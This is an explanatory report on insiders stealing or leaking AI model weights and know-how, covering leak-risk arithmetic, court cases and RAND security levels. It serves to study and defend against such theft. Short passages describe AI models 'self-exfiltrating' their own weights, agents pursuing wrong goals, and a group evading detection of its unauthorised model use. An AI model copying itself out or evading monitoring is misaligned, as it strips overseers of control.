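# The malicious insider scenario: how a small group could obtain a powerful AI early and spread it before others can respond

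## What the scenario claims

The malicious insider scenario concerns the period when only a few people have access to a powerful artificial intelligence (AI). In it, one of those people, or a group working through them, takes a copy and uses or spreads it before the public and its defenders can respond. Suppose a laboratory (a company or institute that develops the most capable AI models) has trained a model that finds security flaws in software faster than any earlier one. Its staff are still testing the model, and the laboratory has told nobody outside. An engineer on the testing team copies it and passes the copy to four acquaintances, who soon run it on their own computers. They could now break into the systems of banks and hospitals that do not know such a model exists.

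Versions of this worry predate today's AI laboratories. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that an elite group could safely keep to itself an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One reason was that a member might defect to outsiders for power or reward, or after a quarrel. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a current version, in which a single insider compromised by money trouble, foreign recruitment or ideology could steal years of research in minutes.

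### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. For some period only a few people can reach the system.
2. One of them, or someone working through them, is willing and able to take it.
3. What they take works elsewhere.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. Harm can come before defences are ready.

The conclusion is that restricted access, which a laboratory may well have chosen for safety, can give malicious people access first and leave the public unprepared. The argument needs all five premises, so it fails if any one of them is false.

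Premise 1, the restricted period, is the easiest to document. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April, and even then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The documented period for GPT-5 is shorter, at three weeks of outside testing, though OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. Delaney and colleagues think companies may grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would also help their competitors. In that case the restricted period would lengthen again.

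Employees can have different kinds of access to an unreleased model. Many may be able to query it, but far fewer can copy it, and the engineer in the example has to be someone who can. An employee who can only query the model could still misuse it but could not take a copy.

The person in premise 2 is an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access to a laboratory's systems, premises or knowledge, including contractors and partners' staff. A malicious insider knowingly uses that access to steal, leak or sabotage, for personal ends or for somebody else. Carelessness does not count. Among possible motives, Delaney and colleagues list personal grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, counted programmers, testers and even janitors among the people with enough access to tamper with an AI before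 its release. But "willing" and "able" are separate conditions, and a janitor with a key to the building may not have a login. The official US wording on insider harm, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) repeats, is broader than the scenario. It covers any loss or degradation of information, resources or capabilities, including sabotage that removes no files, whereas the scenario requires a copy of the AI to get out.

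Premise 3 is about portability. The group in the example still needs suitable hardware and somebody who knows how to run the model. With both, it can do more with the model than the laboratory's customers could, because anyone who holds the full model can retrain it briefly on new examples ("fine-tuning") so that it stops refusing harmful requests. An insider may not need to do this. Delaney and colleagues note that laboratories keep "helpful-only" versions for internal use, without the safety filters used on public versions.

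The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states plainly that once a model's files are open to public download, there is no way to recall every copy. Hosting sites can delete theirs, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept the files can upload them elsewhere. If the files haven't been published and the only copy is on one group's machines, police who found it early might be able to seize it. Premise 4 is therefore close to certain after publication but much less certain before it.

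Premise 5 comes down to timing. Call the head start H: the time for which the thieves hold the capability before defenders hold it or know of it. Call the preparation time P: the time defenders need, once warned, to put protection in place. If the thieves need a time A to turn their copy into an attack, they can strike before defences are ready whenever

A < H + P.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the group needs 10 days before it can do damage, while defenders learn of the theft after 30 days and then need 60 more to protect themselves. The group has 80 days in which to do damage. A laboratory can shorten that window through staged access, which means giving the model to chosen defenders before wider release. If those defenders already have the model when the engineer copies it, the 30-day delay falls to zero and they have already done part of the 60 days of preparation. A longer restricted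 period gives them more time to prepare, but it also gives an insider more chances to steal the model.

### What there is to take

So far, this report has used "the system" and "a copy" to refer to several things that a thief would value quite differently. For a model that translates contracts, the source code is the set of human-written programs that train the model, run it and serve it to customers. The weights are the numbers produced by training. They hold the model's abilities, and anyone with access can copy them as files. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how for building such a model, for example an engineer's discovery that showing the model short contracts before long ones halves the cost of training.

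A thief who has only the source code for a translation model would still have to pay a large sum to train it. A thief who has the weights has the trained model and needs only a program to run it. For the leading closed models, this avoids development costs that Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who has only the insight behind the model has no working translator, but a rival company that learns of the insight could build one for half the money.

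Insights are also the hardest of these to protect. RAND, an American research institute, judges them harder to protect than weights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) because they are scattered across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. In a case from October 2026, American prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. He has not been convicted, and OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). If the accusation is right, he was trying to capture conversation, one of the routes RAND describes. The former Google engineer in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing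 AI secrets* (2026) took more than 2,000 pages of documents on chips and the software that coordinates them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

Writers before about 2020 tended to call all of this "source code". Many of them expected a general AI to be a program whose intelligence lay in its design, which people would write out line by line. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, conceded the danger that terrorists might "fork" such a project, meaning copy the public code and develop it in a direction of their own. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 about hackers who modify or steal the source code of unfinished software. If a fairly compact program were the whole AI, that program would be the thing to steal. The abilities of today's models are mostly in their weights, and the code is worth stealing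 largely for the insights in it.

Older statements about leaked source code need reinterpreting before anyone applies them to a current laboratory. "Source code" could mean a working AI, for which the modern equivalent is the weights, or the secret of how to build one, which is closer to know-how that an engineer can carry out of the building in his head. Bengio and colleagues still use the term in the older way. Their glossary entry on security gives leaks of a model's source code as an example and does not mention weights.

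### Where the scenario stops

Four other ways for a powerful AI to do harm look similar and call for different remedies. The borders with them are not clean.

Delaney and colleagues leave aside outside hackers who have no help from within, because a model in internal use is probably no easier for an outsider to steal than one already on sale, and may be harder. The restricted period gives its special advantage to people who are already inside. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a RAND list of attacks that puts bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates under "human intelligence", separate from break-ins and attacks through suppliers. A hacker who logs in with a password bought from an employee belongs to the insider scenario, because the employee knowingly lent his access. If the hacker had tricked him into revealing the password, the case would not belong. Extortion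 still counts under the definition above, since the victim acts knowingly, though against his own wishes. A spy who gets himself hired is an insider from his first day.

When a laboratory chooses to publish a model's weights, the model is called open-weight. A responsible developer can test such a model before release and filter dangerous material out of its training data. Stolen weights may not have been prepared this way, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and they may belong to a more capable model than any that developers have published.

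Employees who leak out of principle are hard to classify. One who posts the weights online because he thinks no company should own them is a malicious insider by the definition, even though "malicious" describes his motives badly. One who tells a regulator that the company has hidden a failed safety test is a whistleblower, and no one gains a dangerous capability from what he discloses. Real disputes can be less clear. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say they lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's interests. One says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. The dispute as reported is about communications,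 not a copied model, so it falls outside the scenario whichever side is right.

Leaders can misuse their own laboratory's AI without stealing it. If they turn an unreleased model on their political opponents, controls that stop an engineer from copying files would not prevent it. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt listed a subverted leadership separately from a defecting member. A founder who sends a copy to a private server against his board's decision has features of both. He is better treated as an insider, because he has betrayed access that the laboratory gave him and the copy is now outside its control.

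Usage varies most on whether an AI that copies itself out counts as an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* treats a model with the wrong goals as an insider in its own right and uses the term "self-exfiltration" for a model's attempt to get its own weights out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Delaney and colleagues quote, also counts "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" among insider threats. This grouping makes sense for a company's security team, because some of the same security measures work against both people and models. But it blurs premise 2 of the argument here, which is about what a person wants. If an engineer orders an AI agent to copy the weights, the engineer is still the thief and the agent is a tool.

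Yampolskiy imagined machine-rights campaigners helping an AI escape from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free. This case is harder to classify. If one of the campaigners works at the laboratory, the escape is an insider's act, but what follows doesn't fit the scenario because no group then controls the copy or decides where it goes.

### Keeping the copy or publishing it

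Whoever holds the stolen copy can use it in secret or publish it. The dangers of these two choices differ so much that evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

A group that keeps its copy secret keeps its head start, H, until the laboratory notices the theft or an attack reveals it, because nobody outside the group knows to prepare. But the harm is limited to what a few people can do with the hardware and skill they have, and there is still a chance of recovering the copy.

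Publication ends the head start almost at once, because defenders can download the same files on the same day. With H at zero, the invented numbers above give 50 days of exposure instead of 80. But the possible attackers then include anyone with the means to run the model, rather than just five people, and the model can no longer be recovered. A group can also use the copy privately for a while and then publish or sell it. That may be the worst order of events for defenders, who would have no warning during the secret phase and would then face many more attackers.

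People have drawn opposite advice from this scenario. Goertzel and Pitt cited the risk of a defecting insider as a reason to doubt closed development, and Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, argued that secrecy protects malicious groups but conceded that open code would help unskilled ones. Delaney and colleagues consider the same insider threat and call for tighter access controls, better monitoring and confidential reports to regulators.

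Opening the system to everyone removes premise 1, because an insider would have nothing exclusive to steal. Guarding it more closely weakens premise 2 by making theft harder and thieves easier to catch. The five premises don't establish which policy is wiser, because they support only the conclusion that restricted access *can* put the wrong people first. Open release would also give those people the system, though on the same day as everyone else and without their having to steal it. To choose between the policies, a reader needs to know how often insiders steal and how much defenders could do with the model in the time they would have.

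## How likely a leak from inside is

Premise 2 holds if even one person leaks the model, however honest everyone else at the laboratory is. The risk therefore depends on how many people have access as well as how trustworthy each of them is.

A short formula combines the two. Suppose that n people have access, that each has the same chance p of leaking within a year, and that nobody's choice affects anybody else's. The chance that a given person does not leak is 1 − p. To get the chance that nobody leaks, multiply 1 − p by itself once for each person, which gives (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak in the year is what remains:

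1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is, for example, 0.1%, meaning that one person in a thousand leaks in a typical year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. When n times p is small, the risk is close to that product, so halving the number of people roughly halves the risk. Halving has less effect in larger groups, where going from 2,000 people to 1,000 only lowers the risk from 86% to 63%. If the risk is even across the year, halving the time has the same effect as halving the number of people, so 1,000 people with access for six months, about as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house, have a 39% chance of at least one leak.

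Nobody has measured p. The figure of 0.1% is there only to show the arithmetic, and the result moves a great deal with it.

| Chance per person per year (p) | At least one leak among 50 people | At least one leak among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | almost 100% |

The conclusion depends mostly on the value chosen for p. To measure p, a researcher would have to count the thefts, including those that nobody noticed, and divide by the number of people who had access each year. The number of people with access depends on what could be stolen. Perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory can copy the weights of an unreleased model, while several hundred know an important training technique well enough to explain it to an outsider. The same laboratory could then face a small risk that someone leaks its weights and a large risk that someone leaks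 its techniques.

### Why people do not leak independently

The formula treats each employee as having a very small chance of leaking, independent of the others, even though employees work for the same managers and the same outsiders try to recruit them.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, and in nine years out of ten none of them would leak. In the tenth year, management cancels everyone's shares, and each employee's chance of leaking rises to 1%. Averaged over the decade, p is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak in a randomly chosen year is about 10% instead of the 63% the formula predicts, because all the leaks fall in the bad year. The laboratory should expect about ten leaks that year. For the same average p, a shared grievance therefore makes years with a leak rarer but puts many more leaks in each, and security staff who have prepared for a single thief may not be able to handle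 ten.

Recruitment by outsiders has a different effect, because recruiters target the employees who can reach what they want. If a laboratory cuts access from 1,000 people to 50, and a foreign intelligence service then raises each one's chance of giving in to 2% a year, the yearly risk that at least one does is back up to 64%. A recruiter who succeeds once may also try a colleague. In 2022 a jury found one former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi officials. The authorities accused a second of helping in a similar way, but he left the United States before they could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

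Background checks before employees get access should lower p for everyone who passes, but the checks can miss the same risks in all of them. For example, a check at hiring cannot catch an engineer who falls out with his manager two years later. A rule that two people must approve any copying changes the calculation more fundamentally, because a lone thief would then need a partner or a careless colleague.

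AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, become a new kind of insider when a laboratory gives them staff permissions. An agent that can read the code and start training runs has much of an engineer's access. An employee could use it to get at files they cannot open themselves, and an outsider could try to mislead it. The agent might also pursue wrong goals of its own, which is the concern in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, but premise 2 covers only cases with a person behind them. The formula suits agents badly because a thousand copies of one model should not be counted as a thousand independent chances. They have the same weights, so an instruction that misleads one may well mislead them all.

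### Why insiders steal

Money and the interests of a foreign state often come together. The Saudi government wanted to know about its critics. The Twitter employee whom the jury convicted, a media partnership manager, took bribes for passing users' private information to Saudi officials, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

The best-documented theft from an AI company had to do with a better position elsewhere. Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of documents. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the indictment, which dates his first upload to 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, emails from the head of a young Chinese technology company indicated that it had offered him the post of chief technology officer. Potential investors were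 told that he owned 20% of its stock. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and that November he travelled to Beijing to present it to investors. One Zhisuan document mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence of this (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The jury had heard that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, with a stated plan to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level. But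 he applied in late 2023, and the judge's question was what Ding knew or intended while he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

The ruling matters beyond Ding's case because a thief may have no foreign customer in mind when he makes the copy and find one a year later. His motive on the day of the theft is then a poor guide to where the copy ends up.

In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for a job at its rival OpenAI. An engineer moving between two laboratories in the same country could steal files without the involvement of a spy or a bribe, simply to bring something useful to the new job. This may be the least dangerous kind of theft for the public, because the copy goes to another company with a security team and a reputation to protect.

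American prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, over a hidden recorder. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have left the motive open, writing in October 2026 that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, The Straits Times reported. Money trouble looks unlikely, since he earned $385,000 a year and had received $2.2 million in equity on joining, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly texted him, urging him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative, and that he agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. If that is right, an incentive meant to retain staff also kept an employee who had already decided to leave. His lawyer says he has no special or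 covert ties to the Saudi government.

None of the known cases at AI companies described here was driven by ideology, grievance or coercion, although older writing on the scenario discusses defectors with a quarrel or a cause at length. Such cases may be missing partly because they stay hidden. An employee who is blackmailed into stealing has a strong reason to keep quiet, and an employer who finds out may prefer to deal with it privately. Outside AI, leakers and spies with political motives are well documented.

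The documented motives are mostly commercial. Someone who steals to start a company or impress a new employer has little reason to attack a hospital, and some reason to keep the material away from people who would. So these cases are good evidence that insiders will steal, but weaker evidence that they want to do harm. The theft could still lead to harm if the thief sells the material to someone less careful or loses control of it.

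### The record at AI companies

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole secrets about the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the programs that make thousands of chips work as one machine. The department does not list a trained model among the stolen secrets. Somebody with this material would still have to build a data centre and train a model in it. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

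Ding uploaded the documents to a personal account over about a year. For part of that year, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, he was in China, where he met investors on behalf of the other company. Prosecutors said he told Google nothing about it. Google questioned him in December 2023, after an alert that he was uploading files, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. By then, some 18 months had passed since the first upload and seven since the last one dated in the indictment. Ding told the investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his work and didn't plan to leave. He resigned soon afterwards, and Google then learned about his presentation in Beijing.

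Google had software to detect confidential files leaving its network, but prosecutors alleged that Ding found a way around it, and that a colleague made it look as though he was in the office while he was in China. He needed no unusual technical skill for this. He had legitimate access to the documents, and for a year and a half nobody had a reason to check what he did with them.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the defence had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity would deter others. Chhabria disagreed and called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding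 must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, and he may have to leave the United States. His lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a startup incubator that had invested seed money in it, and on three firms linked to the incubator. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

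It is hard to tell how this outcome affects p for everybody else. A potential thief can see that this one got a year in prison and a ruined career, and that the company he may have hoped to build came to nothing. But the potential thief can also see that nobody stopped the uploads. A prison sentence only matters to someone who thinks he might get caught, and 18 months without discovery would encourage most people to think they wouldn't be.

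xAI says that it noticed sooner. It alleges that Li uploaded its files in late July 2025 and that it discovered this on 11 August, about two weeks later. Like Ding, Li is supposed to have taken things he could already reach as part of his job. The difference in timing is interesting, but it comes from one party's account in a lawsuit. It also does not mean that xAI could get the files back or prevent someone from reading them in the meantime. Two weeks is plenty of time to copy a file again.

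Alfozan was an engineering lead at OpenAI who could enter the building but had no authority to enter the executive conference room where OpenAI found the recorder, according to the criminal complaint described in Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI had no sign that he reached weights or code. Executives used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and partnerships, and prosecutors say they met government officials there around the time of the recording.

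OpenAI found the device on 30 September 2026, two days after prosecutors believe he planted it. It used its own AI models to examine the recorder and work out who had put it there, then called the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings on his computer of meetings or conversations held at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many of them touching on what may be trade secrets. A device planted on 28 September could not have made the earlier recordings. If the prosecutors are right about the dates, the recording had gone on for weeks before anybody noticed.

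In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 23 November they wrote that he had probably captured trade secrets, and the next day a prosecutor said in court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, still ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before him, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The only charge is intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. On 25 November the government asked a court to revoke the bond because he might flee, and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that a hearing on the request was set for 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though his lawyers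 plan to ask for a delay.

The case closest to the scenario involves Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. According to press reports in April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to it through a contractor. If those reports are accurate, people outside Anthropic's chosen partners were using the model within weeks of its announcement. They did not have a copy of it, though, and a laboratory can close an account and check its records of what people asked.

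The incident was an insider case only if somebody on the contractor's side knowingly lent the access. Either way, it shows that n includes people whom the laboratory has never met. If a laboratory gives a model to 40 partner organisations and each lets 25 people use it, that adds 1,000 people. At the illustrative p of 0.1%, the yearly chance that at least one of them abuses or lends the access is again 63%. Staged access helps defenders prepare, as the first section explained, but it also makes a leak from inside more likely.

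Time to discovery in these cases ranges from a few days or weeks to 18 months. This is the part of the head start, H, defined in the first section, that ends when the laboratory notices. The invented example there used 30 days, which is within this range but much shorter than Ding's 18 months. I wouldn't rely on the shorter times in the later cases as a sign of progress, because two of the three cases rest on unproven allegations and so few cases could easily show this pattern by chance.

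### No confirmed theft of weights

At least one person, Ding, has been willing and able to steal from an AI company. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, there had been no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and none of the 2026 cases above changes that. But their finding should be read narrowly, because weights of Meta's LLaMA and of a Mistral model did leak, apparently through people outside those companies who had been trusted with them. Such people count as insiders here.

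A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The public learned of Ding from an indictment, of Li from xAI's lawsuit and of the hidden recorder from a criminal complaint, so each case came to light because somebody went to court. The complaint over the recorder did not name the company, which then confirmed its own involvement. A laboratory that discovers a theft may have no duty to tell the public, and it has reasons to stay quiet, because the news would worry investors and customers and show other thieves that such a theft is possible. A laboratory also cannot disclose a theft it has not discovered.

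Suppose, using invented numbers, that insiders have stolen weights five times, that laboratories notice half of such thefts, and that one in five of the thefts they notice becomes public. Each theft then has a 10% chance of becoming public, so it is more likely than not that the public has heard of none of the five (0.9^5, or about 59%).

Thefts can also take a long time to become public. Ding's first upload was in May 2022, and the public heard about it in March 2024. Anyone who looked for AI thefts at Google in between would have found nothing about him and might have concluded that the company's controls were working. A clean record as of December 2025 is therefore weakest as evidence about the most recent months, when the models were most capable and most worth stealing.

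The lack of reported thefts is better evidence against public leaks than against secret theft. If an insider had posted the weights of a leading closed model online, other people would have downloaded and run them, and the news would have been hard to suppress, so such leaks have probably been rare or nonexistent at the leading laboratories. A group that kept its copy private would leave no such trace, and neither would a foreign intelligence service, which would want to hide what it had. We therefore know least about secret thefts, which are the kind that would let the thieves keep a long head start.

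The same reasoning puts a rough limit on p. If people at all the laboratories together have had 10,000 person-years of access to weights (say, 2,000 people for five years) without a single theft, a p much above 0.03% is hard to believe, because at that value the chance of seeing no thefts would be only 5%. But if only one theft in ten becomes public, the absence of publicly known thefts is compatible with a p of up to 0.3%. For a group of 50 people with access, the yearly risk of a theft is 1.5% at the lower value of p and 14% at the higher one.

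## How laboratories limit access

In the last section's example, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 lowered the yearly risk of a leak from 63% to 5%. How close a laboratory can get to 50 depends on what it is protecting. In RAND's (2024) benchmark for protecting weights against insiders, only 20 people can copy them. But a laboratory needs many more people than that to query the model, test it or write code for the next one, and most of them learn something a competitor would like to know.

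### RAND's scale for weights

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from that 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 ways of stealing weights. These range from cracking passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. RAND described five numbered classes of attacker by their people, time and money. Each security level is the protection needed to stop the class with the same number.

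| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of a typical operation | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Left out |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Left out |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with far less money but real access | Included |
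| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Included, even with a state behind them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Included, even with a state behind them |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. A laboratory could therefore meet SL2 in full and still have no plan for the engineer in premise 2, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against each costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so a laboratory needs both sets to reach SL3.

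These levels are expert estimates that nobody has tested against real attacks. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its class of attacker, but for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

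### Why know-how is harder to hold than a file

RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026, after a 2025 workshop with 20 experts. The newer report lists 44 attack vectors, 38 carried over from the work on weights. The six new vectors include drawing information out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, and using what former employees remember. The report's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker, so insiders again appear at level 3.

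Because a model's weights are a file with a size and a location, the laboratory can keep them on a few servers, forbid copies on laptops and search its network for stray ones. It cannot do the same for an insight, which is partly in people's heads. More people also need the insight than need the weights. Somebody whose job is to make the model run faster, for example, has to understand its design but does not need to copy the weights.

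RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Its example of a valuable but simple insight is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Workshop participants thought an idea that simple could leak in casual conversation at a party. Some insights can even be worked out from a product's behaviour, without any leak.

Conversation also makes it easier for a malicious insider to hide a deliberate leak. Employees let things slip at conferences and over dinner without meaning any harm, and the workshop's experts saw this as a major risk. If a competitor later uses the same technique, the laboratory may not be able to tell whether an employee sold it, an employee let it slip, or the competitor discovered it independently. A copied file, by contrast, may leave a log entry showing who copied it.

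A laboratory doesn't have to keep every secret for years, because some insights give an advantage for only weeks before others find them or something better replaces them. It can also protect different assets at different security levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Such a company would have defences against an insider who tries to take the model, but few designed for one who explains to a rival how to build it.

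### Controlling who can reach the model

The simplest control is to authorise fewer people. For SL3, RAND set limits that depend on the kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on a machine that holds the weights, if the machine lets only a little data out. Up to 50 may work with the weights freely on a network with no outside connection, and up to 20 may copy them. Permissions expire unless somebody renews them. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.1% per person per year, the chance that at least one of 20 people leaks the weights in a given year is about 2%.

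RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface can partly resolve this disagreement. Most researchers want to see how the model responds to an input or to adjust it by further training, and the interface lets them do both without seeing the weights. The laboratory can then let hundreds of people use the model while trusting fewer of them with the weights.

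That leaves the people who can use the model but not copy its weights. The Mythos incident in the last section involved such people. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into the restricted model and then let colleagues use it. If that account is right, the worker was an insider, and limits on who may copy the weights would not have stopped the group, because nobody in it needed a copy.

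Two-person approval is meant to stop a thief who acts alone. At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, including the code that guards the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy of the weights. If two approvers each had an independent 0.1% chance of becoming a thief in a given year, the chance that both would do so would be one in a million. Real pairs are less safe, because a thief can choose a friend or a careless colleague as the second person. Many software systems also have an emergency override, which is why RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass the second approval.

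### Dividing up what people know

Laboratories protect insights mainly by dividing them into compartments. For example, the team that prepares the training data and the team that designs the model know nothing about each other's work, so an insider on either team can give away only part of the method. In RAND's scheme this starts at ISL2 as an informal habit of telling people only what they need for their work. By ISL3 compartments have formal member lists, code names and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption, so even a system administrator in one cannot read another's files. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

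Compartments are weakest where a person or system has access to more than one. Senior managers usually know about several projects at once, and the AI assistants that companies now give their staff usually have access to information about several too. RAND warns that an assistant with broad access to internal files may reveal one compartment's secrets to a member of another. In a broadly similar allegation, a court filing accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer who has pleaded not guilty to planting a recorder, of using an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

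The same article cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anyone there with access to its code could also see the technical details of many company projects. In such a company, the number of people who can leak a given insight may be close to the number who write code.

### Checking and watching people

Under the SL3 benchmark, a laboratory runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to weights again every six months. Repeated screening matters because people's debts and loyalties change after they are hired. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities.

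When thieves are rare, most of the people a screening check flags will be innocent. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom will steal, and its check catches a future thief 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The check will flag about 50 innocent employees and probably the thief, so each flagged person has less than a 2% chance of being the thief. The company cannot sensibly dismiss everyone flagged, so the check is useful mostly for deciding whom to look at more closely or keep away from the weights.

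Vetting can also miss an employee who means well. RAND points out that a recruiter need not admit whom he works for. He can pose as a supporter of a cause the employee already believes in, such as greater openness or slower AI development. The employee may then hand over files believing he is serving that cause, and an earlier check for debts or foreign loyalties would have found nothing.

After the check, the laboratory logs every contact with the weights, uses software to look for unusual activity and has security staff read a sample of the records. It also tells employees that it does this, which may deter some of them. Colleagues can provide warnings too. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure excludes thieves who were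 never caught, who may well have been more discreet.

As the Ding case showed, an insider's theft can look like his normal work. Outsiders can also imitate ordinary use: the group with access to Mythos reportedly asked it only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Some laboratories might plant decoy files that no honest employee has reason to open, although RAND says many experts consider decoys ineffective. Even when monitoring works, it often detects a theft only after it has happened. The laboratory then learns of the theft sooner, which shortens the thief's head start, H, but does not recover the stolen copy.

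### Encryption while the model runs

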